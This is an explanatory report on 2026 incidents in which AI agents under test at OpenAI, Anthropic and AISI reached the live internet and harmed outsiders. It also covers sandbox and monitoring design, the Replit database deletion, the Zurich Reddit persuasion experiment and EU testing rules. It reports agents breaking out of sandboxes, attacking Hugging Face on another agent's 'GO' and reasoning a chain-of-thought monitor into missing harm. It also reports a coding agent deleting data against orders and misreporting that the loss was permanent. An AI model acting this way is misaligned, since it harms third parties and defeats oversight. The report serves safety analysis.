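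| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving its systems |

AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but by then the activity had been going on for three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were misusing Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and security staff found that agents had taken control of it. The staff closed the gaps they knew about and let testing resume on 7 July, but the agents were back on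 the internet the next day.

OpenAI's incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its importance. This was at least partly an ordinary communication failure, since some employees had seen the warning signs but others had the authority to act on them. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chain of thought, but it had not connected them to these tests. It later found that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

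Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic ran its new reasoning monitors on the old transcripts, they caught the other incidents but missed Mythos 5's harmful package. Mythos 5 had argued persuasively that its environment was simulated, so the monitor concluded that nobody was being harmed. A monitor that looks at actions would be harder to mislead this way, and Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

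Outside organisations can't be counted on to notice an intrusion either. Hugging Face detected its intruders before OpenAI did, but it is a technology company with its own AI system for reviewing security alerts. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

### What the number of runs can tell us

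Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. The total counts runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, and a model with no working connection can't harm an outsider however badly it behaves. The rate is probably much higher among runs that were online and gave the model a task it couldn't finish in the intended way.

In OpenAI's figures, the share of agents that attacked Hugging Face depends heavily on which agents are counted. About 700 out of tens of thousands did, or at most a few per cent. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined in. The overall share was small mostly because few agents found the board. It might have been quite different if OpenAI had run the test for another week or launched ten times as many agents.

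In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The usual statistics for independent trials don't apply to these results, because one agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Some of the later runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

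These percentages don't measure how often a customer's agent will attack someone, because the models had hard or impossible hacking tasks and the testers had removed safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its first three incidents. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt.

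iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has reviewed about 40,000 older transcripts for behaviour it had missed. Such reviews are worthwhile because a laboratory has no basis for calling its tests harmless if it has never checked.

### Faulty tests or faulty models?

On 30 July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had a reasonable case. The company had told Claude to attack a target, assured it that everything was simulated, and set no boundaries. Designers of hacking exercises often add realistic details, so a target that looks real may still be part of the exercise. Claude never pursued a goal of its own, and in one of the three incidents it stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic thought that clearly stating which systems were in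 scope would probably have prevented the incidents.

By 9 September, after its rerun experiments, Anthropic had changed its view. It now blamed two faults in the models: biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task.

The July report already contained a good reason for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. A person who had already decided to go ahead might reason like this, but someone who seriously wanted to know whether the internet was real would have kept checking.

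Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. That is surely right, but it doesn't rule out that the models were also at fault. The security company's database would have been safe if the test environment had been offline, or if the model had refused to publish malware without being sure it had permission.

The dispute matters because the two explanations imply different behaviour outside the test. Fixing the set-up removes the danger if nothing else was wrong, but if the models tend to ignore inconvenient evidence, they will also do so when customers use them, where the targets are always real and the safeguards may be the only protection.

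AISI's results fit the second explanation better than Anthropic's do. AISI's tests involved no false statement about the internet, and five of the seven models did nothing of the kind on the same exercises. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe they could not solve the task within its limits, but some agents had all the instructions they needed for the intended solution and still targeted real people. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had seen no need to with earlier models. The other five models may not have been more scrupulous, since some may have lacked the skill or persistence to get that far.

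The OpenAI incident is the hardest to explain as a misunderstanding. Agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and that attacking it was probably unauthorised. One hesitated for that reason, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few others read the message board, decided the plan was unethical, and left. OpenAI blames both the models and the missing safeguards. The model faults it lists include cheating, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. It also found that some of these habits had become more common during training.

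The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's production software gives some support to each side. The same trained model can be dangerous or fairly safe depending on the set-up around it. But the model had the tendency all along, and much of customers' safety comes from instructions and filters that somebody could get around or forget to switch on.

OpenAI's case should worry people who rely on isolation when choosing where to test. Anthropic's test was not isolated by mistake, and AISI's was not isolated by choice, so neither shows isolation failing. OpenAI's test was isolated, but the isolation failed because the agents shared a service that had a route to the internet.

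### A deleted database at Replit

Agents with access to production can also do damage on ordinary jobs, with no hacking task and no disabled filters. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from a user's description. He posted about the project on X as he worked. A little over a week in, the agent deleted the application's live database, although Lemkin had repeatedly told it to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

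Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that an agent in development had deleted data from a production database, and that this should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, a long-established precaution in software engineering. If they had already been separate, the agent would have deleted only a copy of the data.

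One user's experience can't show how often coding agents delete data, but it does show that instructing an agent not to do something is a weak substitute for denying it the access to do it. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

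## Can a sealed environment be realistic enough?

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reduced internet access for the models they test. This makes people outside the tests safer, but agents run by customers or criminals can still use the internet. If tests with restricted access give misleading results, a developer may release a model that is more dangerous than anyone thought.

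### Why evaluators connected their models

A hacker who finds an unfamiliar database will look up its manual, search for known flaws in that version, and perhaps download an existing program that exploits them. An agent without internet access has to work from memory and write the program itself, so it may fail at a step that would take the hacker five minutes. AISI gave its agents live internet access for this reason, as OpenAI (2026) confirms in its account of the test.

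AISI's prompt listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds, but it did not cover what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol did not need the actions it took against outside services to solve the exercise, so AISI could probably have blocked them without making the exercise unsolvable.

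Agents need outside resources for harmless work too. OpenAI's sandboxes carry out a model's actions on a computer, such as editing a PowerPoint file, which may require extra software. OpenAI therefore gave even its offline models access to Artifactory, the package service that its agents later used to break out. A public software library holds far more packages than any one test needs, but engineers can't easily predict which ones an agent will request.

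### OpenAI's offline environment

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an offline world for training and evaluating its frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that the models now browse and search a saved copy of the web. OpenAI intends to keep live access off until it has better safeguards. It can't isolate the models completely yet, because staff still need some outside connections to run and monitor tests.

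Three barriers separate an agent from the internet, according to 日本時事新聞. A sandbox limits what the model can do. The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the job from the physical computer. A third barrier around the whole cluster of computers blocks traffic to the internet. One wrong setting should therefore no longer be enough to let an agent out.

OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models attack them. Constantin reports that the first round used hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents found weaknesses, which OpenAI began fixing, but they found no easy way to escape without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

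OpenAI has also extended its monitoring. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company used to focus on staff use and frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It did not monitor every training job or test in which a model used tools. The new system covers more of these jobs and tests, with several stages of automated review like those for staff sessions.

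If something goes wrong, staff can stop the model from a central system called Control Room. 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's November policy gives these details:

- The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order.
- The halt takes effect on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop button into an experiment.
- The delay arises because those servers store their permission to continue for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.
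- If Control Room itself fails, frontier models used in research stop producing output.

On 20 September, an agent in a training task got limited internet access through a faulty network setting and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started looking into it three minutes later, but the job kept running for about two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after the alarm, and a 35-second switch doesn't help until somebody decides to use it. OpenAI's monitors now stop a job automatically if they detect that a model has reached the internet.

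Thirty-five seconds is also a long time for software. An agent that acts every five seconds can take seven more actions before it stops. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem, and a group of that size would take 70,000 more actions at the same pace.

### New rules at AISI and Anthropic

AISI has restricted internet access but not banned it. After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest evaluations, and on 1 October it announced that it could resume most of its evaluations. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tasks and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped with this work, which AISI describes as a first phase.

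Constantin reports that on 9 October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's rules for outside partners, published on 31 August, allow more exceptions. They cover every organisation that tests Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, Anthropic wants these partners to run hacking tests in a sandbox that connects only to the model's API, which they need because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. It also wants them to keep the API keys outside the sandbox and check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation.

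Partners should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the test begins. The model first checks the sandbox's configuration for mistakes, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise this closely, with internet access turned off and ideally a second sandbox around the first.

Anthropic advises telling the model "You should not access the internet" instead of saying that it has no access. If the seal fails, the instruction still applies, but a claim that the model has no access becomes false and may mislead it, as may have happened in Anthropic's incidents. *Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying only on prompts, so the instruction can't replace the seal.

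Another rule is that partners should confirm that a task can be solved. Anthropic has found that agents often look for another way when their target is offline or the task is impossible. OpenAI saw similar behavior in its long-running model, which often kept looking for a way around an obstacle in the sandbox, whereas earlier models stopped and returned to the user.

A sealed environment that copies the real one poorly can create a security problem. If an exercise depends on a program from a website that the environment leaves out, a persistent agent has a reason to try to break out. Adding a copy of the website removes that reason and makes the test more realistic.

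### What a copy can reproduce

Engineers can reproduce files and software very well. They can copy a company's documents exactly and install the same version of its database. Scripted imitations of services also work well when the rules are simple. A fake payment service can accept a valid card, reject an expired one and return the same error messages as the original.

Stored web pages are adequate for reading if the store holds the pages the agent requests, but even a small share of missing pages can disrupt most long tasks. Suppose the store holds 98 per cent of the pages that agents request, and a research task takes 40 pages. If the gaps are independent, the chance of finding all 40 is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45 per cent. With 99.9 per cent of the pages in the store, the chance rises to about 96 per cent.

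Other parts of the live world are much harder to copy:

| Part of the live world | What a sealed copy gets wrong | Safety questions this affects |
|---|---|---|
| Changing websites | Pages stay as they were when engineers saved them | Can the model exploit a flaw that became public yesterday? |
| Other people's responses | A script or another model answers in their place | Would a deception work, and would anyone raise the alarm? |
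| Accounts | Fake sites may skip identity checks or apply outdated ones | Can an agent get access under a false name and keep it? |
| Payments | No bank or fraud department is involved | Who would stop a bad transfer, and could the victim get the money back? |
| Scale | There are fewer agents and little unrelated traffic | Would many agents work together, get in one another's way or overload a service? |

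Most of these questions are about whether a harmful action would succeed. Testers often just want to know whether the model would attempt it, and a fairly crude copy may be enough to show that. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A saved copy of the tip form can't accept submissions, but an engineer could add a script that records what the model enters and displays a thank-you message. That would have shown that the model was willing to submit a false tip, though not whether a detective would believe it.

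Likewise, a simulated maintainer is enough to reveal a model's tendency to attack software projects, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulations. But a simulation's designers can only assume how often real maintainers would approve the malicious code, because that depends on how careful and how busy those maintainers are.

Even when a task is convincing, the sandbox can reveal that it is a test, because cutting off the internet doesn't remove clues already inside. In April, AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that learns it is working inside AISI has good reason to suspect a test.

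If each agent in a large test has its own copy of the web, testers can't see what the agents would do together. If the agents share one copy and can write to its pages, they can leave one another messages, as OpenAI's agents did in Artifactory. Testers who want to study cooperation have to allow this deliberately and watch for it. Other testers should probably give each agent its own copy.

### Does live access change the results?

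*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that completing a task proves that a system can do it, so test results set a lower bound on the system's abilities. An agent that fails without internet access may lack the skill, or it may have needed a manual that wasn't available offline.

How much sealing a test changes the scores matters a great deal for the choice between sealed and live tests. Neither Anthropic's August account of its new rules nor Constantin's report on OpenAI's offline environment includes a figure for this.

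A laboratory could measure the effect of live access by giving the same model the same tasks with and without it. Suppose the model solves 60 out of 100 tasks with access and 52 without. If each condition used a different set of 100 equally hard tasks, a gap of at least eight would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, even if access made no difference. Using the same tasks makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the model solves 50 tasks both ways, ten only with access and two only without. If access made no difference, those 12 tasks would split at least that unevenly only about 4 per cent of the time. The laboratory should still run each task several times, because a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next by chance.

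Both versions of the test should also give the model the same computing budget, because AISI has found that raising the budget changes an agent's measured ability. An agent with a bigger budget might write a program it would otherwise have downloaded.

Live access can also make a model look more capable than it is. Many hacking exercises have published solutions, and an agent may succeed only because it found one. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. With a stored web, engineers can delete the solutions they know about, so the sealed score could be more accurate for some tasks. To learn how the model solved the ten tasks it failed without live access, the laboratory would have to read the transcripts.

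### Improving the copy

Building a better copy of the internet inside the sealed environment can answer many complaints about realism. The easiest improvement is to record every page and program that an agent requests but can't get. Staff then fetch the useful ones, check them and add them for the next run. Updating the copy every night would leave an agent at most a day behind a human attacker. That delay is acceptable for most purposes, but not for testing how quickly a model can exploit a newly published flaw.

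The argument also applies to smaller conveniences. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, discussed the Hugging Face incident with The Stack, a technology news site. He questioned why OpenAI's sandboxed agents had access to a caching proxy, which fetches files from outside and keeps copies, and called it "entirely unnecessary". Engineers could have installed a fixed set of packages in advance, and the agents would have had no outward-facing service to attack.

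Keirstead's criticism seems right for most exercises, because the designers know at least one solution and what software it needs. It is weaker for open-ended tests, which check whether the model finds a method that nobody expected. A fixed set of tools limits the agent to the methods its testers thought of, whereas an attacker chooses tools after seeing the target.

Making a sealed environment more realistic costs money, and each simulated person or service adds to the cost. Realism also improves unevenly, so a team can spend a year adding pages to simulated websites and still not know whether a real bank would have stopped a payment the AI system made.

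### When to allow live access

The other reply is to allow a narrow live connection for the few tests that need one, and to require testers to justify it each time. Anthropic does this with its partners. If a test of a pre-release model needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator determine whether they can reliably detect and halt any run in which the model exceeds its declared scope. OpenAI promised in August to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lower safeguards.

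Anthropic does not define "reliably", but testers could measure the monitor's reliability without going online by staging violations inside the sealed environment and counting how many it misses. If it missed none of 60 staged violations, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about one in 20. Real violations may be harder to catch than staged ones, especially if the model uses a method the testers did not think of.

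The remaining risk depends on the number of runs as well as the monitor:

expected unstopped violations = live runs × share of runs with a violation × share the monitor misses

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about a fifth of its runs. If a monitor missed one violation in 20, 100 live runs at that rate would produce one unstopped violation on average, and ten runs would produce 0.1. The monitor also has to act in time, because one that reads the log afterwards can only limit the damage. Anthropic's new classifier for its internal tests blocks a suspicious action before the tool carries it out, then ends the task and alerts a person.

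A restricted connection can allow more than it appears to. Testers might let an agent read web pages but not post anything, yet every request for a page sends some information to whoever runs the site. The agent that questioned an outside chatbot in September used a service meant only for looking up internet addresses. Testers therefore have to consider what an agent could send through a connection as well as what it could receive.

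Testers could sensibly limit live access by running every task offline first. In the example above, the model fails 48 of the 100 tasks without access. If the logs show that it asked for something missing in 12 of those, testers need to consider live runs only for those 12, and for some of them they could add the missing file instead. The logs won't show every failure caused by a missing file or tool, because an agent may not ask for a tool it assumes it can't have.

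OpenAI's models regain access to the live internet when staff start using them, but they also gain access to the company's own systems. A model that handles the live web badly can therefore do more damage at that stage than on an isolated test machine. Before staff use begins, the company could observe the model on the live web in a short, closely monitored test on machines that hold nothing valuable.

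## Who may approve a test on real people and other people's systems?

A laboratory's managers can decide to try a model on the live web for an afternoon and put the laboratory's own machines at risk. They can't agree to that risk for anyone else, however realistic and well monitored the test is. A live test can affect three groups of people outside the laboratory:

- Users of the product, such as the customers of an online shop's refund agent. The shop deals with them directly and can tell them about a test.
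- Members of the public who encounter what the system produces. AISI could not have asked the software maintainer whom Claude Mythos 5 tried to manipulate, because it didn't know whom the agent would approach.
- Owners of outside systems, such as Hugging Face. Breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries, even if the intruder means well.

One group can't give permission on behalf of another. For example, a customer who lets an agent send emails hasn't obtained the recipients' permission.

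### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to challenge it. The researchers did not tell the posters, the forum's moderators or Reddit.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) argued that earlier studies of AI persuasion had relied on artificial settings and often on paid participants who knew someone was observing them. It was unclear whether the results applied to real arguments.

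Their software commented on 1,061 posts, choosing at random among three kinds of reply. One used only the post. Another also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their earlier posts. The third came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. The software wrote 16 drafts for each comment, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

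The personalised replies won deltas 18 per cent of the time, the generic ones 17 per cent and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent. People's direct replies to posts won deltas 3 per cent of the time.

The researchers told the moderators about the study in March, and the moderators told the forum in late April. Their post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also argued that the study was low-risk and could help forums resist malicious AI, according to BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors*.

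The moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum, without involving anyone who hadn't agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on members believing they are talking to people.

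The draft says the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the committee's advice was not binding. A university spokesperson told 404 Media, in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had considered the study exceptionally challenging and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers went ahead without telling the participants. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again.

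The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that a data protection official was concerned that the profiling may have broken the law.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before experiments. It at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit then announced it would make formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

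### What a simulated forum would have missed

The researchers could have used old posts and paid readers to learn which arguments people found convincing, but not whether someone would publicly give up an opinion they had chosen to defend, or whether the forum's regulars would notice the bots.

On the second question, the researchers reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. Of all the findings, this one most required a live forum, but it is weaker than it looks because some members may have had suspicions earlier and kept quiet. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure members that discussing the fake accounts would not break one of the forum's rules.

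The persuasion results have problems too. The researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts that were later deleted. If people who felt cornered were more likely to delete their posts than to award a delta, the success rates are too high. The human average includes hasty comments, whereas each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, although the personalised comments also did better than nearly all of the forum's expert members. Some accounts used invented life stories, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the arguments and how much from the lies.

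Researchers can study deception with people who have agreed to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), everyone gave informed consent, but no one was told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants learned at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and the research team received instant alerts about unsafe conversations. People who know they are in a study may be more guarded, which makes the study somewhat less realistic, but asking for consent first seems worth that loss.

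Individual consent still leaves out everyone else who reads a public thread. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the Zurich comments, suggests that researchers may also need to consult the community, disclose AI authorship and avoid impersonating people in places meant for debate.

### EU rules for testing on the public

The EU's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* explains. Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems this way, including those used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

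Suppose a company wants to test software that ranks job applicants, using a real vacancy. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 60*, it would have to do the following:

1. It writes a plan covering the test's aims, methods, participants, duration and monitoring, and submits it to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned.
2. It waits for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
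3. It registers the test in an EU database and gets a unique identification number.
4. It obtains informed consent from the applicants.
5. It runs the test for no longer than necessary and for six months at most. It can extend the test by another six months if it first notifies the authority and explains why.
6. It has qualified people oversee the test, and makes sure that they can reverse or disregard whatever the software recommends.

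Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The company must report serious incidents and is liable for any damage.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* shows that before people consent to a test, they must receive clear information about its nature and aims, how long it should last, and any inconvenience to them. The company must date and document their consent and give them a copy. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people involved, and their data must be deleted afterwards.

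These conditions also affect what the test can show. Applicants with gaps in their employment history may be more likely to refuse, and the company would then learn least about the people the software is most likely to treat unfairly. Hiring someone is also hard to reverse, because the employer would have to dismiss them. The safe course is for a person to make the decision separately from the software, which turns the test into something close to shadow mode.

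The rule that treats an authority's silence as approval looks like a weak point. If the authority is short of staff, a company could start testing on the public under a plan that no official has read.

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act from 27 July. It extended Article 60 to high-risk AI in more products, such as toys and lifts. It also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as cars and aircraft, under national frameworks that they must report to the European Commission.

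Those frameworks must include an agreed plan and most of Article 60's other conditions, including consent and the time limit. They need not include the condition that someone can reverse the system's decisions, presumably because a car's braking can't be undone. It is also unclear how consent would protect a pedestrian, because the Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, and someone who crosses the road in front of the car may not count.

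The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. But the amendments postponed the main duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Until then, the Act seems to place fewer duties on a company that simply releases its applicant-ranking software than on one that tests it on applicants first. (Data protection and employment law apply either way.)

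Companies can also use a regulatory sandbox under Article 57, which is a supervised programme and need not involve an isolated computer environment. The company and the authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time before its release, and the plan can include real-world tests.

| | Article 60 test | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the authority | Approves the plan and can inspect the test | Agrees the plan and supervises the work |
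| Protection from fines under the Act | None specified | Yes, if the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith |
| Liability for damage | The company | The company |

Every member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year after the original deadline. The EU's AI Office may also set one up, mainly for systems whose developer built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

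Article 60 probably wouldn't have covered the Zurich experiment even if it had taken place in the EU, because arguing with strangers on a forum is not in itself a high-risk use.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Under the code, companies should match their evaluations to a model's expected use, for instance by giving the model equivalent scaffolding and tools. They can do much of this with imitation tools in a sealed environment, and the code gives them no right to use other people's systems.

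### Outsiders who test a company's live system

Independent testers may want to examine a system whose owner would rather they didn't. A group that wants to upload a PDF with hidden instructions to the shop's refund agent needs the shop's permission. The model's supplier may also forbid such attacks in its terms, and the payment company may treat a successful attack as fraud.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two voluntary commitments by AI companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from some legal liability, if researchers follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers' accounts from termination. Researchers need both, because a company can end a study by closing an account, without suing anyone.

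The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not be the sole judge of who acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time. A company embarrassed by a finding has a motive to question the finder's intentions.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators they have given access to, provided, among other conditions, that the evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service or misuse customers' data. This promise helps those evaluators more than it helps a stranger with an ordinary account.

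Bounty programmes pay outsiders for problems they find within limits set by the company. OpenAI started one in April 2023 that offered up to $20,000 for security flaws. It excluded attempts to make the model produce forbidden content because, OpenAI said, such problems are rarely separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for ways around a new set of safeguards, which testers attacked before their public release. Neither programme gave outsiders general permission to attack a live model's safeguards.

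Companies have reasonable grounds for some limits on outside testing. A researcher's request for nerve gas instructions looks the same as a criminal's, and the answer is equally dangerous if it leaks. Testers may also come across other customers' data, and any attacker can claim to be a researcher when caught. Approving testers in advance would deal with much of this, but the company would then choose its own critics, so an independent body should probably review the cases of testers it rejects.

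A company cannot give permission on behalf of third parties, such as the people AISI's agents approached. It also cannot make an illegal test legal by approving it. For example, the 2026 amendments ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and their introductory text allows for legitimate red teaming only where national law provides a defence.

### Tests that need no approval

The EU's real-world testing rules do not cover most canary releases. Customer service is not on the list of high-risk uses, and Article 60 applies only before a system goes on the market. The shop must normally tell customers that they are talking to an AI system, but the Act does not require it to tell them that they are among the 1 per cent using the new version.

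Companies often rely on their terms of use instead. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) describes a 2014 study in which researchers from Facebook and Cornell University changed the emotional tone of users' news feeds to find out whether moods spread online. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting a data policy that mentioned "testing" and "research". Critics replied that informed consent requires a clear explanation of the study.

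The case for not asking customers for consent is fairly strong for an ordinary canary release. The shop could lawfully give the new agent to everyone at once, which would expose far more people to any fault, and customers who volunteered for a trial might not be typical. This argument works when the shop honestly expects the new version to be at least as good as the old one. It is much weaker when a company makes a change to manipulate people's feelings, or already suspects that the new version does harm and wants to measure how much.

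Terms of use also bind only the people who accept them. If the new agent starts phoning customers' neighbours to ask whether a parcel arrived, the neighbours haven't accepted any terms, and the rules on real-world testing don't require the shop to ask for their consent.
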